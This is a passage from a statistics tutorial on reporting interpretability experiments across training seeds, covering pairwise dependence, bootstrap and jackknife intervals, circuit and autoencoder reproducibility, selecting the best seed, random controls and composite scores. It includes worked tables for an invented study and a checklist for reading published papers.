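where μ is the average similarity over all possible pairs, a_i is how much more or less run i resembles other runs in general, and e_ij is whatever is peculiar to that pair. The run effects have variance σ_a², the pair effects have variance σ_e², and all of them are independent.

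Now take the average over all pairs. The effect a_i appears in K − 1 of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so its weight in the average is 2/K. The K run effects together contribute K × (2/K)² × σ_a², or 4σ_a²/K. Each pair effect appears only once, so the pair effects average out in the usual way:

Var(mean) = 4σ_a²/K + σ_e²/(K(K − 1)/2)

Suppose there are five runs and both variances equal 1. The variance of the mean is 4/5 + 1/10 = 0.9, so the true standard error is 0.95.

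A researcher who treats the ten pairs as independent would divide the sample variance of the ten similarities by ten to estimate the variance of their mean. A single similarity has a variance of 2σ_a² + σ_e² = 3, but the sample variance averages only 2.33 because some pairs share runs. The researcher's standard error is therefore about √(2.33/10), or 0.48, which is about half the true value. If all the effects are normally distributed, a "95%" interval based on this standard error would contain the true mean only about 71% of the time.

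Training more runs makes the mistake worse. With both variances still equal to 1:

| Runs | Pairs | True standard error | Standard error if pairs count as independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 2.4 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 3.7 |
| 38 | 703 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 5.1 |

The true standard error falls roughly inversely with the square root of the number of runs, while one calculated by incorrectly treating pairs of runs as independent falls inversely with the square root of the number of pairs.

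### Resampling runs and rebuilding the pairs

The bootstrap can handle this dependence if the team redraws runs instead of pairs:

1. Draw K runs with replacement from the K runs.
2. Form every pair of drawn runs and look up its similarity.
3. Drop any pair that matches a run with itself.
4. Average the rest, and repeat many times.

Suppose the draw is runs 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5. Run 1's similarities to runs 2, 4 and 5 each count twice, and the similarities among runs 2, 4 and 5 each count once, which makes nine pairs. The tenth pair compares run 1 with itself, and the team has to drop it because that similarity is 1 by construction. With five runs, an average of two in ten pairs compare a run with itself. If the observed average similarity were 0.4 and the team kept these pairs, the redraws would average 0.52.

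Even with this precaution, the method is weak when there are only five runs. A typical redraw contains only three or four different runs, and there are only 126 distinct redraws. In the example above, the bootstrap standard error would be about 0.86, and the percentile interval would cover the true value roughly 85% of the time.

A better choice for a handful of runs is the jackknife, which leaves out one run at a time, together with all its pairs. If x̄ is the overall mean and x̄₍₋ᵢ₎ is the mean of the pairs that don't involve run i, then

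standard error² = ((K − 1)/K) × Σ(x̄₍₋ᵢ₎ − x̄)²

The interval is x̄ plus or minus this standard error times the t multiplier with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For five runs, the multiplier is 2.78.

| Method, for five runs with both variances equal to 1 | Typical standard error (true value 0.95) | Approximate coverage of a "95%" interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the ten pairs as independent | 0.48 | 71% |
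| Resample runs, percentile interval | 0.86 | 85% |
| Leave out each run in turn, t interval | 1.03 | 96% |

The jackknife standard error is slightly too large because it overstates the contribution of the pair effects. A valid interval is also very wide, at about ±2.9, compared with a standard deviation of only 1.7 for a single similarity. Under any method, five runs give little information about how similar new runs would be.

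Tieman and Markou used the resampling method on a much larger set to test whether language models that write differently also make different mistakes. For each of the 703 pairs that 38 models form, they measured how differently the two models organise their text, judging by how much one model's answer helps a compression program shorten the other's. They also measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks. Comparing models in pairs raises the same problem as comparing training seeds. Differences between individual models accounted for 59% of the variation in the ranks of the first measure and 61% to 85% in the second.

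To check the method, they simulated 300 data sets in which the two measures were unrelated. The nominal 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in nine of them (3.0%), compared with an expected 5%. This result is compatible with a true error rate of about 1.4% to 5.6%, so the intervals are probably accurate or slightly too wide. The simulation tested a rank correlation across 38 models, so it does not show that resampling works for an average over five runs. Leaving out one model at a time gave intervals of nearly the same width on every benchmark.

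The study's main result uses a different interval. After accounting for how capable the models are and how similar their answers are in meaning, Tieman and Markou report an average correlation of −0.216, with an interval from −0.309 to −0.122, so models that write differently tend to share fewer mistakes. That interval comes from a t calculation over ten benchmarks that all use the same 38 models, so an unusual set of models would shift every estimate together without widening the interval. When they resampled models, the interval excluded zero on only four of the ten benchmarks. The correlation was negative on all ten, which is encouraging, but the evidence that it would hold for new models is weaker than the main interval suggests.

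### Circuits found repeatedly in one model

The usual similarity measure for circuits is the Jaccard index, which was used in the study of 75 Pythia circuits. Its values are lower than many people expect. Two circuits of equal size that share 72% of their connections have an index of 0.56, and they would need to share 89% to reach 0.8.

When Méloux and colleagues repeated their circuit search on 100 resampled versions of each data set, the average index between the resulting circuits was 0.56 across three language models and three tasks. Circuits were more alike when found on newly generated data sets (0.79) or paraphrased prompts (0.80). They take this to mean that the general mechanism is more stable than the individual connections. Sampling noise doesn't obviously explain why fresh data gave a higher figure than resampling, because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two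 fresh samples of the same size. The difference may instead come from something else that varied between the experiments, such as larger data sets.

They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. This would be a useful minimum for claims about which connections belong to a circuit. But only the data varied while the language models stayed fixed, so a circuit that passes could still look quite different in a copy of the model trained from another seed. The 100 resamples form 4,950 pairs, but each experiment still has only one trained model.

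Researchers can also use the resamples to choose the circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) run the search on many random subsets of the data and count how often each component appears. They include a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than a share τ, and otherwise make no decision. They prove that, with high confidence, these decisions would stay the same if a limited number of examples were added, deleted or replaced. If each subset omits each example with probability p, the limit is log(1.5 − τ)/log p, rounded down. With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.9, the limit is five changes. This guarantee, too, applies to a single trained model.

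The analyst's settings can matter more than the sample of prompts. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. The settings included the search method, how to disable a connection, the metric, the size threshold and the evaluation seed. The task was to work out who receives something in a sentence, such as completing "Anna and Tom were talking, and Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". Of the combinations, 7,561 produced a usable circuit, and the average Jaccard index between these circuits was 0.14.

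This figure is low partly because the circuits vary in size, from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 connections can't have an index above 0.001 with one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one. About 18% of the pairs combine these two sizes.

Mahale calculates no p-values across the combinations because they are a designed grid, not a random sample of possible analyses. Adding more options to the grid would make a p-value smaller without any new evidence. Mahale computes intervals by resampling combinations, never pairs. The interval for the average index runs from 0.138 to 0.142. It is narrow because the grid is large, and it describes only this grid, on one model and one task.

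Mahale's bootstrap keeps pairs that match a circuit with itself. With 7,561 combinations, these pairs hardly matter because they make up only about one in 7,561. In one analysis, however, the groups had only two to five combinations and these pairs dominated the results, and Mahale reports those estimates without intervals.

The study also shows how averaging over pairs can mislead. Mahale used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a statement about its size and whether the early, middle or late layers contribute most. The statements differed in 73% of pairs of real circuits and 68% of pairs of random circuits of the same sizes, so the real circuits seem less consistent. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the result reversed, and the statements differed in 27% of pairs for the real circuits and 42% for the random ones.

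The reversal happens because a large random circuit touches nearly every component of the model, so the program always produces the same statement about it. This trivial agreement lowers the pooled rate of disagreement. The corrected comparison also averages over sizes. Real circuits were more consistent than random ones at every size up to 200 connections, but less consistent from 500 to 2,000, where the program mostly or always produces the same statement for random circuits. The smaller sizes are the better evidence that the search finds something real.

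Fixing the evaluation seed lowered the rate of different statements only from 73.2% to 73.1%, while fixing the metric lowered it to 59%. An analyst who repeated the search with several evaluation seeds and one set of settings would therefore miss most of this disagreement. (Circuits with different connections may still do the same job, which requires a separate test.)

### Autoencoder features across training seeds

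Research on autoencoder features comes closer to the invented team's question because it varies the training seed. Gerasimov and colleagues compared 96 autoencoders that differ only in their initial weights. They chose one as an anchor and counted how many of the other 95 contained each of the anchor's features. For a single feature, the 95 comparisons are independent, because the anchor is fixed and each of the other runs enters only once. The standard error of the share of runs in which the feature reappears is then at most about 5 percentage points. An average over the anchor's features still describes only that anchor, so Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the analysis with five different anchors.

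The average reappearance rate of 75% combines features that almost always reappeared with features that rarely did. In the main setting, 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. A study with five seeds could not have sorted the features this way, because a feature with a true rate of 75% would reappear in all four of the other runs 32% of the time and look perfectly stable.

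The design of the autoencoder changes these shares considerably. The designs below differ mainly in how they limit the number of active features, and each has roughly 60 active at a time:

| Design | Variance explained | Features in at most 5% of other runs | Features in at least 95% of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic (ReLU with a penalty) | 83% | 0.3% | 81% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 88% | 2.8% | 72% |
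| JumpReLU | 88% | 3.4% | 62% |
| TopK | 89% | 9.8% | 52% |

The basic design is the most reproducible but reconstructs the activations least well. With longer training, the share of unstable features in the TopK design fell, then levelled off near 8%.

A feature that fails to reappear may still reflect real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one run span nearly the same region of activation space as those of another. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained on these data recovered the plane but divided it up differently with each seed, so those 20 features reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the other 80 reappeared almost every time. An overlap score for individual features would count this as disagreement, even though the runs recovered the same plane. But when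 they trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply.

All of these figures count two features as the same if they point in similar directions, but such features may still behave differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this in two models that process images. In each of three settings, Li trained five autoencoders, sampled 128 features from each, and matched every feature with one in each of the other four autoencoders, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. Li then removed each feature from the model's activations and, separately, removed its match. A pair passed if the difference between the two resulting changes in the model's output was at most half the size of the change from removing the original feature.

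In the three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. These shares are far above chance, since none of 4,608 pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches among the trained features. But similar directions did not guarantee a pass. In the setting with the lowest share, 512 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the directions the features write and the directions that activate them, and 208 of those pairs failed.

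Li computes intervals by resampling the 640 features while keeping each feature's four pairs together, which is correct for a claim about these autoencoders. The intervals don't cover new training seeds, because the autoencoders stay fixed. Based on the published counts, this omission seems minor here. In the lowest setting, the share that passed ranged from 10.7% to 14.8% depending on which autoencoder supplied the first feature. Sampling 128 features from each would produce a range of about 6 points even if the autoencoders were equally good, and the other two settings give a similar result. But with only five autoencoders, this comparison could easily miss a moderate difference between seeds.

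Researchers can also compare whole layers without matching individual features, but the result depends on the measure. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) compares copies of BERT that differ only in their training seed. PWCCA measures similarity using directions in the two networks whose activations correlate across inputs. By this measure, the seventh layers of two copies were further apart than the seventh layer was from any other layer of its own network. The two seventh layers were much closer together by CKA, which compares which inputs have similar activations in each network.

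Ding and colleagues then used the distance between seeds as the threshold for counting a change. They deleted the smallest directions of variation from the last layer until the altered layer was further from the original than another seed's layer was. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the directions, and a probe's accuracy had by then fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). With PWCCA, they had to delete about 55%, and accuracy had fallen only to 75%. Depending on the measure, a layer can therefore lose a lot of information and still be no further from the original than another seed's layer is.

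To compare layers, Ding and colleagues averaged over five separate pairs of models. If no two pairs share a model, the pairs are independent observations, and an ordinary t interval is valid. However, the average is less precise than one over all possible pairs. With ten runs and both variances equal to 1, the standard error is 0.77 for five separate pairs and 0.65 for all 45.

### Which pairwise claims need a test

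Many statements about pairs of seeds only describe the runs a team trained, so a p-value would add nothing to them. The team needs a significance test when it compares groups of runs or claims that a pattern would appear in new runs.

| Claim | How to support it |
|---|---|
| B's eight autoencoders share 40% of their features on average | Describe the pairs; add an interval based on runs if the claim extends to new seeds |
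| Runs 2 and 5 are the least alike | Describe |
| The circuit depends on the analyst's settings | Describe the whole grid, without p-values |
| Two circuits overlap more than chance would produce | Compare with random circuits of the same size |
| B's runs resemble one another more than A's do | Test, with the training seed as the unit |
| Models that write differently make different mistakes | Test, with the model as the unit |

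Two random circuits of 200 connections in Mahale's version of GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections, have an expected Jaccard index of about 0.003. Almost any search method will find circuits that overlap more than that, so the size of the overlap is more informative than its statistical significance.

Suppose the invented team wants to claim that B is more consistent than A. It can subtract the average similarity of A's 28 pairs from that of B's 28, then apply the jackknife to this difference, leaving out both runs of one seed at a time. For an exact p-value, it can adapt the sign-flip test. The team swaps the labels A and B on the two runs of some of the eight seeds, rebuilds both sets of 28 pairs and recalculates the difference, repeating this for all 256 ways of choosing which seeds to swap. The swaps create pairs that combine an A run from one seed with a B run from another, so each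 of the 28 pairs of seeds needs four similarities, or 112 in all. The team never has to compare the two runs that share a seed, because they are always in opposite groups.

The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/256, or 0.0078, the same as for eight paired scores. Like the sign-flip test, this test assumes that the choice of method makes no difference at all, so a significant result alone does not prove that B is more consistent. Including the claim among the team's other planned tests adds one test to the family rather than 28.

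## Which summary statistics to report

The invented team now has eight differences for each metric and a corrected test for each claim. Most readers of its paper will see only a few summary numbers, and different summaries of the same eight differences can give them very different impressions.

### What each statistic describes

Loss recovered is the best example because its difference is positive for some seeds and negative for others. From lowest to highest, the differences are −0.5, −0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0 and 2.5 points.

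| Statistic | Loss recovered | What it describes | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean paired difference | 1.0 | B's average gain over A | The seeds fall into groups |
| Standard deviation | 1.10 | How far single seeds spread around the mean | Readers take it for uncertainty about the mean |
| Standard error | 0.39 | How precisely eight seeds estimate the mean | Readers take it for a 95% interval |
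| 95% t interval | 0.08 to 1.92 | Plausible values for the mean over many seeds | Readers expect the next seed to fall inside it |
| Median | 1.0 | The middle seed | Few seeds lie near the middle |
| Interquartile mean | 1.05 | The average of the middle half of the seeds | The discarded seeds are the failures |
| Range | −0.5 to 2.5 | The worst and best seeds | Studies have different numbers of seeds |
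| Seeds favouring B and A | 6 and 2 | How often B wins | Some wins are tiny |
| Standardised paired effect | 0.91 | The mean in units of the standard deviation | Training is very stable or very erratic |
| Coefficient of variation | 110% | The standard deviation as a share of the mean | The mean is near zero |

The t interval is the right choice for a claim about the methods, but only four of the eight observed differences lie inside it. Someone who plans to train one more pair of autoencoders needs a wider interval, because a single new difference also varies around the mean. That interval is the mean plus or minus 2.365 × 1.10 × √(1 + 1/8), or −1.8 to 3.8 points.

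The median resists outliers but can change sharply with one value when the data fall into two groups. If seed 3 had given 0.3 points instead of 1.5, the mean would have dropped from 1.0 to 0.85 and the median from 1.0 to 0.45. With eight seeds, the interval from the second-lowest to the second-highest difference covers the true median only 93% of the time, so an interval with guaranteed 95% coverage has to span the full range.

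The range grows with the number of seeds. For normally distributed results, it averages 1.7 standard deviations with three seeds, 2.8 with eight and 3.7 with twenty. Two ranges are therefore comparable only if they come from equal numbers of runs, as in *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers* (2026). The study removed some of the shortcut connections that carry a layer's input around it and trained five matched seeds for each variant. The worst run of one partial variant had a loss of 6.508 and the best run of another had 7.568, so their ranges don't overlap. If the ten runs were interchangeable, the two groups would separate completely in 2 of 252 arrangements (p = 0.008). The study also trained a single run with no shortcuts, which had a loss of 7.584, and treats it as a reference point because one run has no spread. One run is too few to tell whether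 the weaker variant is better than having no shortcuts.

A count of wins is easy to understand but imprecise. If B won with six seeds out of eight, its true rate of winning could be anywhere from 35% to 97%. Even eight wins out of eight are compatible with a rate as low as 63%.

The standardised paired effect is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, which equals t/√n. It is 2.3 for probing accuracy and 0.91 for loss recovered. Krishnamachari gives Cohen's benchmarks, by which 0.8 is large, but warns against using them in place of knowledge of the field. The benchmarks also refer to a different ratio, which divides the mean difference by the standard deviation of the scores themselves. A gain of 0.05 points would have a paired effect of 2.5 if the differences had a standard deviation of 0.02, although no user would notice the improvement.

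The coefficient of variation works best for scores that are well above a meaningful zero. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study of adapting models that process images and text, retrained one configuration with three seeds. The coefficient averaged 28% over eight datasets and ranged from 12% to 43%, so the study treats small differences between its single-run results as ties. These figures exclude a dataset on which the three scores were 0.00, 0.00 and 0.01. The coefficient there is 173%, and it would be the same if the third score were 10 or any other positive number. The coefficient is also a poor summary of differences between methods, because they are often near zero. In the invented study, it is over 1,200% for disentanglement.

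### What "±" can mean

The team could report its result for loss recovered as 1.0 ± 1.1 (standard deviation), 1.0 ± 0.39 (standard error) or 1.0 ± 0.92 (95% interval). All three are correct, but a reader who assumes each is a 95% interval would think the first result very uncertain and the second quite secure. With eight seeds, one standard error on either side of the mean covers the true value only about 65% of the time.

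The opposite problem arises when a paper prints "1.0 ± 1.1" from eight seeds and never defines the symbol. The reader can try each meaning:

| Meaning of ± 1.1 | Implied standard error | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.39 | 2.58 | 0.037 |
| Half the width of a 95% interval | 0.46 | 2.15 | 0.07 |
| Standard error | 1.10 | 0.91 | 0.39 |

This check is useful for *EVAF* (Han, 2026), which presents a method for writing selected experiences into a language model's weights. The abstract gives a recall score of "54% ± 44%" with the method and 1% without it, but does not define the ±. With four seeds and the 1% treated as fixed, the p-value would be 0.095 if 44 is a standard deviation, 0.31 if it is a standard error, and 0.03 if it is half of a 95% interval. Han calls the effect not significant, which rules out the last meaning. The abstract also calls the result a 54-fold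 amplification. Like the coefficient of variation, that ratio is fragile when its denominator is small, and a baseline of 2% would have made it 27-fold.

A comparison also needs an interval for the difference, not just one for each method. Krishnamachari points out that two separate intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant.

### A results table for the invented study

A minimum report contains every seed's value, the mean difference with its interval, the number of seeds and what they varied, which tests form the family and how many there are, and both raw and adjusted p-values. For the invented study, this fits in one table and a caption.

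| Metric | B − A for seeds 1 to 8, in points | Mean difference (98.75% interval) | Raw p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing accuracy | 1.2, 0.8, 1.5, 0.4, 1.1, 0.9, 1.6, 0.5 | 1.0 (0.49 to 1.51) | 0.0003 | 0.001 |
| Automated-description score | 1.8, −0.2, 1.4, 0.2, 1.2, 0.4, 1.3, 0.3 | 0.8 (−0.04 to 1.64) | 0.015 | 0.046 |
| Loss recovered | 2.0, −0.5, 1.5, 0.5, 2.5, −0.2, 1.8, 0.4 | 1.0 (−0.3 to 2.3) | 0.037 | 0.073 |
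| Disentanglement | 0.6, −0.8, 0.3, −0.1, 0.5, −0.6, 0.9, −0.4 | 0.05 (−0.68 to 0.78) | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The caption could read, "We trained A and B once each with each of eight seeds. The seed sets the initial weights and data order, and all runs use the same language model and prompts. We compared A and B on four metrics with two-sided paired t-tests and adjusted for the four tests using Holm's method. The intervals are Bonferroni t intervals for four metrics, so they can include zero when Holm's test is significant."

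The team should also publish the 64 original scores in an appendix, because readers can't tell from the differences alone whether B did well or A was badly trained.

Krishnamachari recommends giving the size of the effect first, then its interval and the conditions under which it holds, and the test result last. Following that order, the team could defend these sentences:

> Over eight paired training seeds, B scored 1.0 point higher than A on probing accuracy (98.75% interval 0.49 to 1.51; adjusted p = 0.001), and it scored higher on every seed. B's 0.8-point advantage on the description score was significant after correction (adjusted p = 0.046) but not under a sign-flip test, so it needs replication. The results for loss recovered and disentanglement are inconclusive.

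The team could not defend the claim that B is better on three metrics out of four, or that it leaves disentanglement unchanged.

### Best seeds and first seeds

Reporting the best seed inflates a result, and the inflation grows with the number of seeds. For normally distributed scores, the best of five runs averages 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the best of ten 1.5 and the best of sixteen 1.8.

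The competition entry in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* fits this pattern closely. With the original seed, the error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 2,600 examples. Retraining both sizes with three new seeds gave averages of 3.97% and 4.07%, so the benefit of more data disappeared. The submitted model was the best of sixteen runs (four training sizes with four seeds each). All sixteen averaged about 4.05%, and the new seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points within each size. With that average and spread, the best of sixteen runs should have an error rate of about 3.5% by luck alone.

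The result from the best seed is the right evidence for a claim about what is possible. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on artificial data with ten seeds in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Their theory concerns which concepts an autoencoder can represent, so for each concept they report the seed whose features best picked it out. On a concept surrounded by others, the best seed scored 0.887 for a ReLU autoencoder and 0.958 for a TopK one, where 1 is perfect.

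These two scores don't show that TopK usually does better, because if two designs have the same average, the one whose scores vary more across seeds will tend to have the higher maximum. Zhang and colleagues pool the autoencoders from all ten seeds for a separate analysis of how concepts relate to one another. A comparison of training methods needs the ten-seed mean and standard deviation next to the best result, so that readers can see how unusual the best run was.

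The first seed can be just as misleading, because researchers often follow up a result only when it looks impressive. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) removed attention heads from the language model Gemma 4 31B in a reinforcement-learning task. With the first seed, removing one selected head did 3.2 times as much damage as removing a control head. Over five seeds, the ratio averaged 1.82 and ranged from 1.17 to the first seed's 3.20. If 1.82 is a simple average, the four new seeds average about 1.5. The paper reports p = 0.039 from a one-tailed test that includes the first seed. A two-tailed test would give 0.078.

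### Single random controls

The control head in *Borrowed Geometry* was also a single choice. Removing it caused a loss of 16.7 points, compared with 53.3 for the selected head. When the study tested all 32 heads in the layer, the average loss was 25.9 points and the control ranked 23rd. The loss from removing the selected head was about three times the control's but only about twice the average. Removing any one of three other heads caused an even larger loss, and the paper concludes that the selected head is important but not uniquely so.

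The rerun of the random control in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* shows how much the danger varies between models. The seed determines which heads to remove, and the percentages are the model's accuracy at continuing a repeated sequence.

| Model | No removal | First random removal | Mean of eight more | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.40 | 0.75% to 1.95% |
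| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.49 | 3.85% to 15.60% |
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 8.20 | 0.65% to 28.30% |

Removing random heads may have no effect on the model's accuracy on average. The 95% t interval for the average of the eight new controls runs from about 1.2% to 14.9%, which includes the accuracy with no removal. A reader who saw only the original Pythia control would conclude that removing random heads makes the model nine times as accurate.

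The paper recommends at least five control seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough when the effect is small. This rule is risky because it relies on the first seed to reveal the problem. Pythia's controls ranged from below the baseline to far above it, so a first result near 4% would have looked reassuring, and no more seeds would have been run.

Removing the candidate circuit from Pythia reduced accuracy to zero, lower than in any of the nine controls. This supports the circuit's importance, but the smallest possible one-sided p-value with nine controls is 1/10, and reaching 0.05 requires at least nineteen controls.

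*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares candidate heads with whole distributions of matched controls, on data it did not use to find the candidates. It also found that the effects of removing a head before the step that mixes the heads' outputs were almost unrelated to the effects of removing it afterward (a correlation of 0.057 across 144 heads). If researchers remove heads incorrectly, adding more controls will not help, because every control will share the error.

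### Averages across metrics

A composite score reduces several metrics to one number. The simple average tested earlier (p = 0.020) gives B an advantage of 0.71 points. Averaging works only because all four metrics run from 0 to 100. If the team had recorded loss recovered on a scale from 0 to 1, that metric would hardly affect the average.

Dividing each metric's differences by their standard deviation removes the units and lowers the p-value to 0.012. But it gives the most weight to the metric with the most consistent seeds, here probing accuracy, whether or not that metric matters most. Estimating the weights from the same eight seeds also adds noise, so the team should take the weights from pilot runs or set them in the plan.

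Ranks avoid the problem of units by ignoring the size of each difference. B wins 25 of the 32 comparisons, but this count treats a win of 0.2 points on the description score the same as a win of 1.8. A sign test on all 32 comparisons would give p = 0.002, but that is pseudoreplication. A t-test on the number of wins per seed gives p = 0.026. When a study ranks more than two methods, the comparison between A and B also depends on which other methods it includes. Adding ten variants that fall between A and B on one metric would widen the gap between A and B on that metric from one rank to eleven.

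No composite shows which metrics produced it. Without probing accuracy, B would still lead by 0.62 points on the simple average, but the p-value would rise to 0.06. The composite also doesn't show that disentanglement is evenly split between the methods.

A composite that subtracts one quantity from another can improve when the thing it measures gets worse. Notaro, Rossato and Puthusserypady (2026), in *Alignment De-Identifies Without Aligning*, studied whether different people's brain recordings represent imagined movements in similar ways. They tracked both the agreement between people and the gap between that agreement and a ceiling that reflects how reliable the measurements are. Training a network to make people's representations more similar reduced the gap by 0.057, but only because the ceiling fell by 0.074. Agreement also fell, from 0.153 to 0.135.

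Even those changes are uncertain, because Notaro and colleagues attribute 57% to 69% of the variance in these measures to the seed. Without the extra training objective, the ceiling ranged from 0.252 to 0.456 across three seeds, a spread much larger than the fall of 0.074.

### Robust averages from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning researchers faced a similar problem earlier, with many tasks and few runs per task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended putting scores from all tasks on a common scale, pooling them, and reporting the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. They estimated its uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples runs within each task. Their software library, rliable, helped make these statistics common in the field.

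The interquartile mean suits a benchmark with 26 games and five runs per game, because about 65 scores remain after trimming. With eight seeds and one metric, only four remain. For loss recovered, the standard t interval for a trimmed mean has 3 degrees of freedom and runs from −0.5 to 2.6 points, compared with 0.08 to 1.92 for the ordinary mean. A percentile bootstrap interval would be narrower, but unreliable with so few seeds.

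Pooling the metrics first creates a different problem. In the invented study, the interquartile mean of all 32 differences is 0.71, the same as the ordinary mean to two decimals. But the eight values it drops from the bottom include all seven comparisons that A won. In a study where training occasionally fails, trimming could remove every failure, so the average would describe only the successful runs.

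For five to ten seeds, the ordinary mean with a t interval, reported alongside every seed's value, is a better default than the interquartile mean. The interquartile mean is useful as a second summary to show whether one extreme run drives the result. It can be the main summary when a study covers dozens of comparable tasks and reports its failures separately.

### A checklist for a finished paper

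A reader can check most of these points with a calculator, starting with those that could invalidate everything after them.

1. The claim is about a training method, but n counts prompts or features. Take one number per training run and calculate t as the mean times √n divided by the standard deviation, with n as the number of independent runs or seed pairs. If there is only one run, limit the claim to that run.
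2. Some runs are missing. Compare the number planned with the number reported, give each missing run the worst score observed, and see whether the conclusion holds.
3. The paper reports the best, selected or first seed. If it gives the seed mean, use that instead. Otherwise, move a best-of-five score 1.2 standard deviations towards the average and a best-of-ten score 1.5. *Gaze World Model* (2026), on predicting where people in videos are looking, makes this easy because it reports that its selected model scored within one standard deviation of the seed mean.
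4. The new method has several seeds, but its rivals' scores come from earlier papers. *MORE* (2026), a method for training reasoning agents, averages three seeds and compares them with such scores. Multiply the standard deviation by √(1 + 1/n) and the t multiplier to see how large a gap chance could produce. For *MORE*'s standard deviation of 0.141 points on school arithmetic problems, the answer is 0.7 points, if the rival's training is equally variable.
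5. The paper never defines "±". Calculate the p-value under all three meanings and trust only conclusions that hold under each.
6. A bootstrap interval comes from ten seeds or fewer. Divide its half-width by 0.63 for five seeds, 0.78 for eight or 0.82 for ten to approximate the t interval.
7. The tables contain more tests than the correction covers. Count the tests and apply Holm's rule to the published p-values. *Gaze World Model* gives four uncorrected values for one change to its training: 0.005, 0.007, 0.04 and 0.17. They become 0.020, 0.021, 0.08 and 0.17, so two of the three significant results remain.
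8. An exact test has too few seeds. For a sign-flip test, multiply 2/2ⁿ by the number of tests. If the answer is above 0.05, no single result could have passed Bonferroni's rule.
9. A finding relies on one random control. Treat it as a single draw, and remember that K controls cannot give a p-value below 1/(K + 1).
10. The paper concludes that an effect is larger on one metric because only that metric is significant. Test the difference between the effects, seed by seed. In the invented study, B's advantage is 0.2 points larger on probing accuracy than on the description score, with p = 0.26.
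11. The paper treats a non-significant result as proof of equality. Check whether the 90% interval lies entirely within a difference too small to matter.
12. The headline is a composite score. Recalculate it without each metric in turn, and look at the parts of any ratio or gap separately.
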